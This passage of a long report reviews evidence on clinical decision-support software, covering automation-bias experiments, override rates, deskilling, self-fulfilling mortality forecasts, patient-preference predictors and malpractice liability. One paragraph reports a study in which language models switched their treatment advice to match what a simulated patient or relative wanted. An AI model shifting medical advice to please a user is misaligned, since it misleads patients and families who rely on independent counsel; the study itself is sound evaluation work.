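| Missed treatments, where the condition was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments, where it was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the additional needless treatments, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did without software. For every 100 conditions that needed treatment, they left 31 untreated when they had no software and 42 when the software withheld its predictions. That increase was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues say that missed treatments may be more harmful than needless ones in this illness.

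They suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken an abstention to mean that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other conditions. If the second explanation is right, the problem may not arise when software withholds every prediction about a case, as it could in a screening programme. An earlier experiment in wildlife conservation, which showed or hid the whole prediction, found that abstaining reduced the harm from inaccurate advice.

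Familiarity with decision-support software may matter too. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used it in their practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to compare these groups reliably, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

Clinicians may behave differently with real patients than in an online survey. The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by checking them against the known diagnoses. Real software cannot do this, so it would show more wrong predictions and withhold more correct ones. The unaided cases always came first, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the comparison.

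### Why the experiments disagree

In a 2023 experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from software. The least experienced chose the correct category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%. Sánchez (2026) reviews this and later work in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and does not establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

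Software may be wrong about cases that are hard for everyone, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of its advice from the difficulty of the case. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden to diagnose 21 photographs of eardrums, first alone and then with predictions that the researchers had invented. Correct advice raised accuracy from 67% to 83%, and wrong advice lowered it from 41% to 25%, a change of 16 points in each case. The gap between the two final figures is much larger, at 58 points, because participants were already 26 points less accurate on the photographs that later came with wrong advice.

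The benefit of advice therefore depends on how often it is right. If the software is right in a share *a* of cases, these figures give an average change in accuracy of

16*a* − 16(1 − *a*) percentage points.

In the ear study, the advice was right for 86% of photographs. This gives a gain of about 11 points, which matches the overall rise from 64% to 75%. If clinicians responded the same way to software that was right only 55% of the time, they would gain less than 2 points. A referral range contains many of the cases where software is least reliable, so advice that helps across all patients may be almost useless there.

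Many of the conflicting results come from differences in the mix of right and wrong predictions. The predictions that Jabbour and colleagues selected for withholding were mostly wrong, whereas *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) used only correct ones. In that experiment, 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye read 20 chest X-rays, first without software and then with a box around any collapsed lung the software had found. Doctors caught 55% of subtle collapsed lungs without the software and 85% with it. They had first called these lungs normal in 339 readings, and after the alert they requested a CT scan in 211 of them.

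Cırıl and colleagues' counting method overstates the improvement. They counted a case as caught if the doctor had identified it at first or wanted a scan afterwards, so the figure could only rise. Their starting figure of 55% also excluded doctors who were unsure and already wanted a scan, and including them would raise it to about 71%. Even so, the 211 new requests show that a correct alert can help doctors catch a diagnosis they had missed.

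Software that marks findings may also help doctors detect a collapsed lung. If it draws a box around a faint line that the doctor overlooked, the doctor can go back and check it. But a radiologist who is given a 40% probability for a shadow they have already studied has nothing new to check. This difference could help explain why software with marks appeared to help radiologists in MASAI, while CheXpert's probabilities did not help on average.

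Experience protected clinicians in some studies more than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested how false alarms affected doctors checking scans for bulges in the brain's arteries. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the software but only 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without it. But in the ear study, wrong advice lowered accuracy from 56% to 36% even among doctors with at least 11 years' experience. The aneurysm result rests on only 30 readings per group. Experts may also find it easier to dismiss a marked blood vessel than to reject a plausible diagnosis of an ambiguous eardrum.

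Studies of whole diagnoses and treatment plans also conflict. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. Nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 fictional cases, then saw a Google model's recommendation for each and could revise their plan. The share of plans that followed clinical guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Ratings improved for 25.5% of plans and fell for 3.0%.

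These doctors received a complete recommendation for every case, and most of their changes added something they had left out, such as a test or a possible diagnosis. More complete answers scored higher, but that does not necessarily mean patients would do better. Bergamaschi and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Google, cite a trial of another assistant in primary care that improved treatment plans without significantly reducing treatment failures within 14 days.

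### Designing the review step

A hospital can ask clinicians to decide before they see the software's advice, but wrong advice can still mislead them. Everyone in the ear study first diagnosed the photographs alone, and wrong advice still lowered their scores by 16 points. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a similar problem among 94 radiographers and students. Participants judged X-rays of arms and hands, then saw a heat map and the software's diagnosis with its confidence. The software was right for only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally helped, but not when it was wrong or when students were judging X-rays that showed an injury.

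Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which deciding first made people less likely to accept advice, whether or not it was correct. A better reason for an unaided first reading is that it provides an independent opinion. A second look may also affect how jurors judge a missed finding. The main drawback is the extra time required, which may not be available in an emergency.

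Showing clinicians the software's uncertainty has not solved the problem either. CheXpert's predictions were probabilities, and those in the middle of the range misled radiologists most. The ear and X-ray studies also displayed probabilities or confidence levels. A probability does not show whether the software has found anything the clinician has not already considered. A display that separated new evidence from evidence the clinician had already considered would address the double counting more directly, but none of these experiments tested one.

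Clinicians cannot reliably judge from their own confidence whether software advice is wrong. In the ear study, wrong advice reduced accuracy by 16 points but left average confidence at 3.2 out of 6. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) reports that clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and that their confidence did not track the software's accuracy.

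If a hospital hides uncertain predictions, it also has to decide what to tell the clinician. It could mix referred cases with a random sample of cases the software would have cleared, and label neither group. Clinicians could then infer less about the software's prediction from seeing a case in the queue, and the hospital could use the same sample for its audit. The experiments described here did not test this approach. Mixing the cases would also reduce the share of sick patients in the queue. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2024) warns that a list with an unusually high share of cancers may shift radiologists' thresholds without their noticing.

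Another option is to give clinicians organised information without a recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with 35 trauma clinicians, who had limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians had no software in some cases, an on-screen summary of the patient's data in others, and in the rest a summary followed by a risk score and recommendations. The recommendations were right 75% of the time.

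When software gave recommendations along with a summary, clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times those without software, and 2.2 times in cases with borderline risk scores. The summary alone did not clearly improve decisions, but the difference between the summary with and without recommendations could be due to chance.

The timing of clinicians' answers weakens the case for recommendations. Clinicians settled on most answers before the recommendation appeared, and 64% of those early answers were correct, compared with 55% when they had only the summary. The recommendation cannot explain that difference. After it appeared, correct recommendations led clinicians to fix 15 wrong answers, and incorrect ones led them to abandon 2 right answers. This ratio is encouraging, but it comes from only 17 decisions.

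Training is a natural response to these problems. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 175 university students classified fictional tissue samples with software that made errors. Warning them about the errors made them less likely to adopt the software's bias. Results from doctors are less encouraging. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI still followed wrong advice, and the CheXpert radiologists had to pass a comprehension test before they started.

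Practice in judging one's own accuracy might work better than general warnings. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data from the 227 radiologists. Among those with similar accuracy, radiologists with better calibration, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, gained more from the software. The effect was small, about half a percentage point for a typical difference in calibration between radiologists, and some other measures of calibration gave no clear result. The analysis did not test whether feedback would improve calibration.

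### What override rates reveal

A hospital can easily count how often clinicians override the software, but it can't infer automation bias from a low rate or careful review from a high one. The table groups the decisions in the ear study by whether the participant was right before and after seeing the advice.

| Alone | With advice | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,848 | 148 |
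| Right | Wrong | 284 | 174 |
| Wrong | Right | 784 | 44 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 746 | 411 |

Participants rejected correct advice 1,030 times and reached the right diagnosis against wrong advice only 192 times. They overrode about 22% of the correct advice and at least 25% of the wrong advice, so an override was only weak evidence that the software had made a mistake. The accuracy that Hedman and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper implies about 800 rejections of correct advice rather than 1,030, but even then most of the identifiable overrides would have been wrong.

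In GEMINI, senior readers dismissed 96% of the software's alarms. This was mostly appropriate because few of the flagged women in the screening programme had cancer, but the same rate would have been disastrous in the ear study.

Agreement with the advice is equally ambiguous. In 2,848 decisions, the advice confirmed a diagnosis the participant had already got right. In another 784, correct advice led the participant to fix a mistake. An override rate counts both as agreement, along with cases in which the participant gave up a correct diagnosis to follow wrong advice.

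Researchers can make a similar error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast imaging simulation, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the software's wrong suggestion. Some of those doctors might have made the same mistake alone. In the ear study, participants gave 585 wrong answers when shown wrong advice, but 411 of those answers had already been wrong without it.

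Override rates are more useful for spotting change than for judging whether the overrides are good. A sudden rise may follow a software update or a change in the patients, and large differences between clinicians with similar cases show that they are applying different standards. To judge the overrides themselves, the hospital needs to know what the clinician thought before seeing the software's advice, as well as the patient's outcome.

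In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing the software's output. Some had overlooked a finding that the software highlighted, which a supervisor can check against the image. Others trusted the software more than their own judgement. Trust in the software was also the main reason when residents' confidence changed but their assessment did not.

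### Loss of skill

Clinicians who decide referred cases alone need to stay good at working without software. The best-known warning comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Sánchez reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations before software came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in patients or working conditions could explain some of the fall.

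The software can still improve care while it is running. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, it raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. However, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026), a Norwegian study, points out that more recent results from routine practice cast doubt on that benefit, and that there is still little evidence on how the software affects skill over time.

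Software may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors trained with detection software to doctors trained conventionally. The first group later scored better on quality measures in their own colonoscopies. The study used past records from only six doctors, so differences in their ability or patients could explain the result. Software could also be teaching beginners what to look for while making experienced doctors less attentive.

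Neither colonoscopy study tested partially autonomous reading, which could affect skill differently because clinicians stop seeing most of the clear cases. A hospital can monitor clinicians' skill by having them read a random sample of all cases without software, starting before the scheme begins. It would need about 800 unaided examinations before the start and about 800 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%.

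## Borderline decisions that depend on values

Patients who face the same risk of another clot can reasonably differ about taking anticoagulants, because they weigh the harms differently. Decisions about life support often depend on the patient's values in the same way. Forecasts cause another problem there, because doctors who withdraw treatment after a forecast of death make it come true. Researchers have nevertheless proposed a wide role for software in such decisions, from predicting survival to predicting what an unconscious patient would have wanted.

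### What a forecast leaves open

Suppose an intensive care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it. The first has a 90% chance of survival in the unit and 70% on an ordinary ward. The second has a 50% chance in the unit and 10% on the ward. Software that ranks patients by predicted survival in intensive care would give the bed to the first, but the bed raises that patient's chance by only 20 percentage points, compared with 40 for the second patient. Giving it to the second patient would save more lives on average.

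Counting years of life reverses the answer. If the first patient is 30 and would live another 50 years, and the second is 80 and would live another 8, giving the bed to the first gains an average of 10 years of life, and giving it to the second gains 3.2. Some people would draw lots instead, because they think both patients have an equal claim. People can disagree about which patient should get the bed even if they agree on all the probabilities.

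With an extremely premature baby, intensive care may save a life or only prolong dying, and some survivors have severe disabilities. According to *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026), decisions for adults are usually more straightforward because the patient's own wishes guide them. A newborn has never had wishes about treatment that could guide the decision, and two sets of parents who hear the same odds may disagree about what is best for their child.

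Deciding whether to detain a patient who may be at risk of suicide means weighing a possible death against a certain loss of liberty. Suppose software flags 1,000 patients, 10 of whom would otherwise die by suicide, and detention would prevent half of those deaths. Detaining all of them would mean detaining 200 people for each death prevented. More accurate software would lower that number, but someone would still have to decide how many detentions are acceptable to prevent one death.

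### Two families with the same forecast

Suppose two patients have severe brain injuries, and doctors give both families the same forecast. Both patients will die without life support. With continued treatment, each has a 55% chance of dying within six months, a 30% chance of surviving but depending on others for daily care, and a 15% chance of regaining at least partial independence.

To compare the options, give death a value of 0 and partial independence a value of 1, and subtract 0.05 for the burden of further intensive care. Let v be the value the patient would place on a dependent life. Continuing is better when

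0.15 + 0.30v − 0.05 > 0,

which means when v is above about −0.33.

The first patient had often said she would be content as long as she could enjoy her grandchildren's company. If her v is 0.4, continuing treatment has a value of 0.22, and her family should ask for it to go on. The second had said he would rather die than have others wash and feed him. If his v is −0.6, continuing has a value of −0.08, and his family should let him die. The forecast also matters, because continuing would suit both patients if the chances of independence and dependence were reversed, to 30% and 15%.

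*End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most seriously ill patients considered incontinence, life on a breathing or feeding tube, or needing care from others to be as bad as death or worse. Relatives may have different priorities. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 37% of the 218 patients prioritized prolonging life, compared with 52% of their relatives. Independence in daily activities was a priority for 88% of the patients and 65% of the relatives.

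### Values inside the software

Developers have to define a good outcome before they can train software to predict it, and a clinician who sees only a percentage may not know which definition they chose. Many cardiac arrest studies classify an outcome as poor if the patient is conscious but dependent on others after three or six months. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) classified the same condition at hospital discharge as a good outcome, because most such patients improve over the following months.

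The definition of a "good outcome" can greatly change the estimate. If a patient has a 10% chance of waking up and living independently and a 30% chance of waking up but staying dependent, the chance of a good outcome is 10% under a strict definition and 40% under a broad one. The first family would want the 40% figure, and the second would want the 10% figure. Software that showed the probability of each outcome separately would serve both families.

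Defining a good outcome involves a value judgment even when the standard is very high. *Favourable outcome in a subset of ultra-severe traumatic brain injury patients* counted only full or nearly full recovery as good, partly to avoid opinions about what makes a life worth living. But leaving out people who live independently with some limitations is also an opinion about their lives.

The time at which researchers measure the outcome also matters. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) describes a study from the University of Pittsburgh in which more than a third of patients who were fully dependent three months after the injury regained at least partial independence by two years. Software trained on three-month outcomes would count the patients who later improved as failures.

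The choice of threshold also depends on values. By the threshold formula, continuing treatment whenever the chance of recovery is above 1% implies that a lost recovery is 99 times as bad as treatment that fails. A 10% threshold implies that it is only nine times as bad. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus*, which covers prolonged seizures, reports that its panel thought most patients and families would consider a wrongly pessimistic forecast that led to death far worse than a long period of uncertainty. The panel therefore required strong evidence before recommending a predictor, while recognising that people's values vary greatly.

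### How a forecast makes itself true

A hospital can check the calibration of screening software against later diagnoses, because a score does not give anyone cancer. A forecast of death is different if doctors act on it. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, explain the problem with a hypothetical patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant:

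1. Software trained on earlier patients predicts a 9% chance of survival.
2. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. This patient does not qualify.
3. The patient dies, which appears to confirm the forecast.
4. Other transplant patients die in the same way, and the developers retrain the software on their records. It now predicts a 0% chance of survival.
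5. ECMO improves, but the hospital never discovers that it could now save such patients, because none of them receives it.

The usual measures of a prediction model's accuracy can improve even while its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves this mathematically and illustrates it with radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. In the example, a hospital treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the rule withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit.

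As an invented example, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When all receive radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Radiotherapy does nothing for the first group, but without it only 20 of the second group survive that long. The new rule therefore leads to 20 more deaths within six months. It also widens the gap in survival between the groups, so the software's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

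A calibration check would reveal the harm in this example, because the software predicted 40% survival for the second group and only 20% survived. But if the hospital then recalibrates the software to predict 20%, the check will no longer reveal the harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that software that is well calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment is useless for those decisions, because it has not changed any outcomes.

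Useful software can look inaccurate for the opposite reason. If it warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse and doctors prevent the collapse, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore recommend randomly assigning hospitals or units to work with or without the software and comparing patient outcomes. They also recommend models that estimate each patient's outcome under a specified treatment, ideally using data from randomised trials. Models built from ordinary patient records depend on strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

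### Patients who might have recovered

Doctors' forecasts can start the same cycle without software. *Burying our mistakes* reports that as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Researchers can only estimate what would have happened to those patients otherwise.

Elmer and colleagues studied the records of 2,391 patients who were unconscious after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 1,431 had died either after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest in cases where doctors might have limited treatment. Groups of three or four experts, drawn from 38 specialists around the world, reviewed each of these deaths. Each expert independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

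| Chance of recovery | At least one expert gave this chance | All experts gave this chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of deaths | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The study's main result, 63.8%, includes cases where only one expert in the group thought the patient had any chance of recovery, even a very low one. The median estimate was below 1%. The figures therefore show that experts often disagree about cases recorded as "death", but not that most of these patients would have lived. If researchers counted all the uncertain deaths as possible recoveries, the share of patients with a good outcome would rise from 26% to 86%, and a range that wide is too imprecise to guide decisions.

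The experts also knew that these patients had died, and had trained in hospitals where deaths after withdrawal seem to confirm doctors' forecasts. Both could have made them too pessimistic. But they did recognise clear recoveries. When the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, the median estimate was above 50%.

Sanders and colleagues (2024) used actual outcomes instead in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*. They started with 90 patients with severe brain injuries who had died after doctors withdrew treatment, and matched 80 of them to similar patients whose treatment had continued. Of the 56 patients with continued treatment who were followed for six months, 31 had died. More than 30% of the survivors had regained at least partial independence. Among those whose condition had made withdrawal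 most likely, recovery to that level appeared only at 12 months.

Matching cannot account for everything that doctors and families knew, so the patients who died may have been in worse condition than their matches. The results are still a reason not to hurry. *Rethinking life-support decisions* (Harvard Gazette, 2024) reports that hospitals typically ask families to decide within 72 hours. But Shawn Eagle, who led the Pittsburgh study, told UPMC that patients who recover well often do not follow commands until nearly two weeks after the injury.

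None of these studies tested software, but software trained on the same hospitals' records would learn from the same deaths. Leaving those patients out of the training data would not solve the problem, because the remaining patients generally had better prospects. Hospitals should at least record deaths after withdrawal of treatment separately, so that developers do not mistake the effect of a decision for the natural course of an illness.

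### Predicting survival

Survival forecasts are most useful when the patient can still discuss them. *Prediction of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Outcomes for Arrest in Surgical Settings* (Chen, Justice and Allen, 2025) used information available before surgery to predict outcomes for patients whose hearts stopped around the time of an operation. In 6,405 cases, the AUC was 0.80 for death and 0.78 for being unable to go home afterwards. A surgeon could discuss these forecasts with a patient in advance and ask whether she would want resuscitation.

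General-purpose language models can also estimate survival, and patients can consult them without a doctor. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) found that the models' accuracy varied across cancer types and hospitals, and warned that a wrong or poorly explained estimate could cause psychological harm.

A more accurate forecast may not change the decision. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* reports a randomised experiment with written cases in which software made clinicians' survival estimates more accurate but did not change their decisions about palliative care or about discussing future treatment with the patient. Clinicians may have been slow to act on the information, or the decisions may have depended on factors other than expected survival.

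### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

When patients cannot speak for themselves, doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have chosen, and relatives often get this wrong. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies that asked patients about hypothetical illnesses and asked their relatives to guess the answers. The review covered 2,595 patient-relative pairs and 19,526 paired answers, mostly about life-saving treatment. Relatives' accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025). Across the studies in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, median accuracy was 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%.

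The ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting patients' wishes from surveys of people with similar characteristics. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), the first working test of the idea with machine learning, used survey answers from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest. One model used only demographic data, another used data likely to be in medical records, and a third added information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time.

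That is less impressive than it sounds. If 65% of people want resuscitation, a program that always predicts "yes" is right 65% of the time without using any information about the patient. Relatives' accuracy should be judged against the same baseline. A hospital comparing programs with relatives should look separately at how often each wrongly predicts refusal or consent, since the first error may lead to a death and the second may impose treatment the patient dreaded.

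Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to train a language model on one person's emails, medical records, interviews or other writing. They had not finished or formally tested a prototype when they wrote the paper. No one can fully check such a model on the patients who need it, because those who die cannot confirm the prediction, and those who recover may have changed their minds because of the illness. Earp and colleagues suggest testing it on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing that ability. Even a good prediction of past wishes could be out of date, because about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

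Existing language models can also advise relatives based on a patient's written wishes. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, three experts rated a model's advice on 50 simulated cases. The advice was meant to reflect the patient's documented values, but it scored lower on that (an average of 3.58 out of 5) than on medical plausibility (3.92).

### Ethical advice and shared decisions

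Language models can also recommend what to do when values conflict, but their recommendations reflect values too. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) gave models dilemmas about rare diseases and found that they favoured distributing resources equally over doing the most for the individual patient. Another model had written the dilemmas, and the study did not compare the answers with those of ethicists or families, so it does not show whether this tendency is a mistake. A family asking for advice about one child would still want to know about the tendency.

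Models may also change their advice to suit the person they are talking to. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), a simulated patient or caregiver discussed treatment with a model, while the medical facts and the patient's recorded preferences stayed the same. By the fifth turn of a neutral conversation, models had switched their advice about 15% of the time. When the speaker favoured an inferior option, they switched 45% of the time, whether the speaker was the patient or the caregiver. A determined relative could therefore obtain advice that appears to support their view independently.

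A hospital can test for both problems by changing one thing at a time. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) provides a template by presenting the same medical case with no stated preference and then with each of 12 patient statements, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. The recommendation should change when a relevant value changes, but not when someone merely repeats a demand.

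The order in which software lists treatments can influence patients too. Critics argue that a ranked list undermines a patient's autonomy because the patient's values did not determine the ranking. Gerdes replies in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare* that an unranked list of cancer treatments may overwhelm the patient, who has to compare them pair by pair. On this view, a ranking gives the patient and doctor a manageable starting point that they can reorder. That works only if they know what the ranking measures. Otherwise, a list ordered by expected survival would mislead the second patient with a brain injury, who cared more about independence.

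### How large a role to give software

Supporters of a larger role for software point to how much the judgements of doctors and relatives vary. In almost half of the deaths that Elmer and colleagues studied, the experts' estimates were at least two steps apart on a seven-step scale. Software would give identical patients the same forecast, but it would also apply the same value judgement to everyone. If its threshold were based on an underestimate of the value of life with a disability, the bias would affect every patient in the hospital rather than one doctor's patients.

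Software might avoid the prejudices of individual doctors, but its predictions of what a patient wants can reflect past injustice. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates* attributes this partly to cultural preferences and partly to historical mistrust of medicine. A program trained on those orders cannot distinguish between these causes. Ignoring ethnicity would not fully solve the problem, because it could make predictions less accurate for people whose preferences differ from the majority's.

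The case for using software to predict a patient's preferences is strongest when the patient has no one to speak for them. Earp and colleagues argue that even a program no more accurate than a relative would give these patients some influence over their care. Such a program might also ease the burden on relatives who fear making the wrong choice alone. Using one to settle a family dispute is harder to justify. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* opens with a 26-year-old woman in a vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Critics cited by Earp and colleagues say that software should clearly outperform relatives before anyone uses it to overrule them.

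Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped develop the Swiss predictor, objected that respecting a patient requires grasping the patient's personal reasons, which a language model cannot do. Earp and colleagues replied that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma, even if nobody knows his reasons. A model could also point to evidence, such as an old email in which he said he would never want to live that way, and his family could judge how much weight it deserves.

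If such an email exists, though, the family may not need the prediction. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that software should retrieve the patient's own words instead. This would make errors easier to catch, since relatives can check a quotation but not a probability. Retrieval would do little for someone who never wrote about illness or death. Earp and colleagues would address the difficulty of using private messages by asking people for permission while they are well and running the model on a local computer.

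Developers can let users choose which values the software follows. The software company Kitware (2025) has described a method for steering language models towards the values of chosen human decision-makers in military medical triage. This makes the values easier to inspect and change, but someone still has to choose the decision-makers. In a civilian hospital, patients could reasonably expect to know who chose them and why.

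Relatives seem to favour a limited role for computer predictors of what a patient would choose. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Twenty-one supported the use of predictors, but a common view was that relatives should decide how to use them. Some feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor because they had tried to do what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen.

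### Disagreeing with a suicide-risk flag

A patient at risk of suicide can usually speak, so a clinician can compare a warning from software with what the patient says. In 2022, Stroud, Curtis and colleagues interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors at one American health system for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some of the doctors discussed a hypothetical program that flagged patients at risk of suicide.

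One family doctor imagined talking to a flagged patient, concluding that there was no immediate danger, and then learning that the patient had died. The doctor worried that the flag would count against them. A psychiatrist thought that doctors who simply trust the machine would be blamed just the same: "It's still the psychiatrist's fault." Another psychiatrist expected software to be wrong sometimes and asked who would then be at fault. These doctors were reacting to invented cases, so their comments show what they fear but not how they behave when a real flag appears.

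The fear could still affect patients. If a patient dies by suicide after a doctor dismisses a flag, there is a record of the warning, but a needless detention leaves no comparable proof of a mistake. Doctors may therefore detain people whose risk they would otherwise consider too low, which lowers the threshold for detention without anyone having decided to do so. Outcomes will not easily correct this, because when a detained patient survives, the record looks the same whether the detention saved a life or the flag was wrong.

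A hospital can reduce the pressure by deciding in advance what a flag should lead to. It could require a prompt conversation with a clinician, and base any decision to detain on what the clinician learns. It also needs to have help available. Another family doctor told Stroud and colleagues that a flag recommending a counsellor was no use to a doctor who had no counsellor to offer.

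## How the law judges a clinician who follows or overrides the software

Some of the doctors who discussed suicide-risk flags expected blame whether they followed the software or overrode it. To hold a clinician liable for a wrong decision, however, the patient has to show that it fell below the standard of a reasonably competent clinician. Legal scholars mostly think that software advice has changed this test very little so far. Mock jurors give the advice more weight, and they are harsher on a radiologist who misses a finding if the software had flagged it. Courts have decided too few cases to show whether real verdicts will follow the same pattern.

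### What a patient has to prove

Most malpractice claims are for negligence. The patient must prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, that the clinician breached the standard of care, and that the breach caused them harm.

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. If a clot is the cause, a drug called t-PA can dissolve it, but the drug can be disastrous if the patient is bleeding into the brain, so a radiologist first checks a CT scan for blood. The radiologist reports no bleeding, the patient receives t-PA, and a small bleed becomes a large one.

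The patient could easily establish the duty and the harm, but causation is harder to prove, because the patient must show that a correct report would more likely than not have prevented the damage. If only 40 in 100 such patients would have avoided brain damage after a correct report, the claim will normally fail, however careless the reading was.

Software advice matters mainly to whether the clinician breached the duty of care. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a clinician is liable for failing to make a reasonable choice, not for making the wrong one. The court has to judge the decision by what the clinician knew or should have known at the time.

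In the United States, a lay jury usually hears from experts hired by each side, whereas German judges rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed medical expert, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). Most American claims settle before trial, but lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

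### Eight outcomes for one brain scan

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) sets out how American law would probably treat a doctor who uses software. It distinguishes eight cases, according to whether the software's advice was within the standard of care, whether the advice was right, and whether the doctor followed it.

Suppose the stroke patient's scan shows a faint bright patch that competent radiologists would report as a possible bleed, so the patient would not receive t-PA. "Possible bleed" is then the standard advice, and "no bleed" is nonstandard.

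| Software's advice | Truth | Radiologist's decision | Effect on the patient | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible bleed | Bleed | Follows, no t-PA | Avoids a dangerous drug | No |
| Possible bleed | Bleed | Overrides, t-PA given | The bleed grows | Yes |
| Possible bleed | No bleed | Follows, no t-PA | Misses a useful drug | No |
| Possible bleed | No bleed | Overrides, t-PA given | The drug treats the clot | No |
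| No bleed | No bleed | Follows, t-PA given | The drug treats the clot | No |
| No bleed | No bleed | Overrides, no t-PA | Misses a useful drug | No |
| No bleed | Bleed | Follows, t-PA given | The bleed grows | Yes |
| No bleed | Bleed | Overrides, no t-PA | Avoids a dangerous drug | No |

The radiologist is liable in only two of the eight cases. In both, the radiologist departs from standard care and the patient is harmed. The software is right in one and wrong in the other, but this doesn't affect liability. Doctors who want to avoid liability therefore have a reason to use software only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

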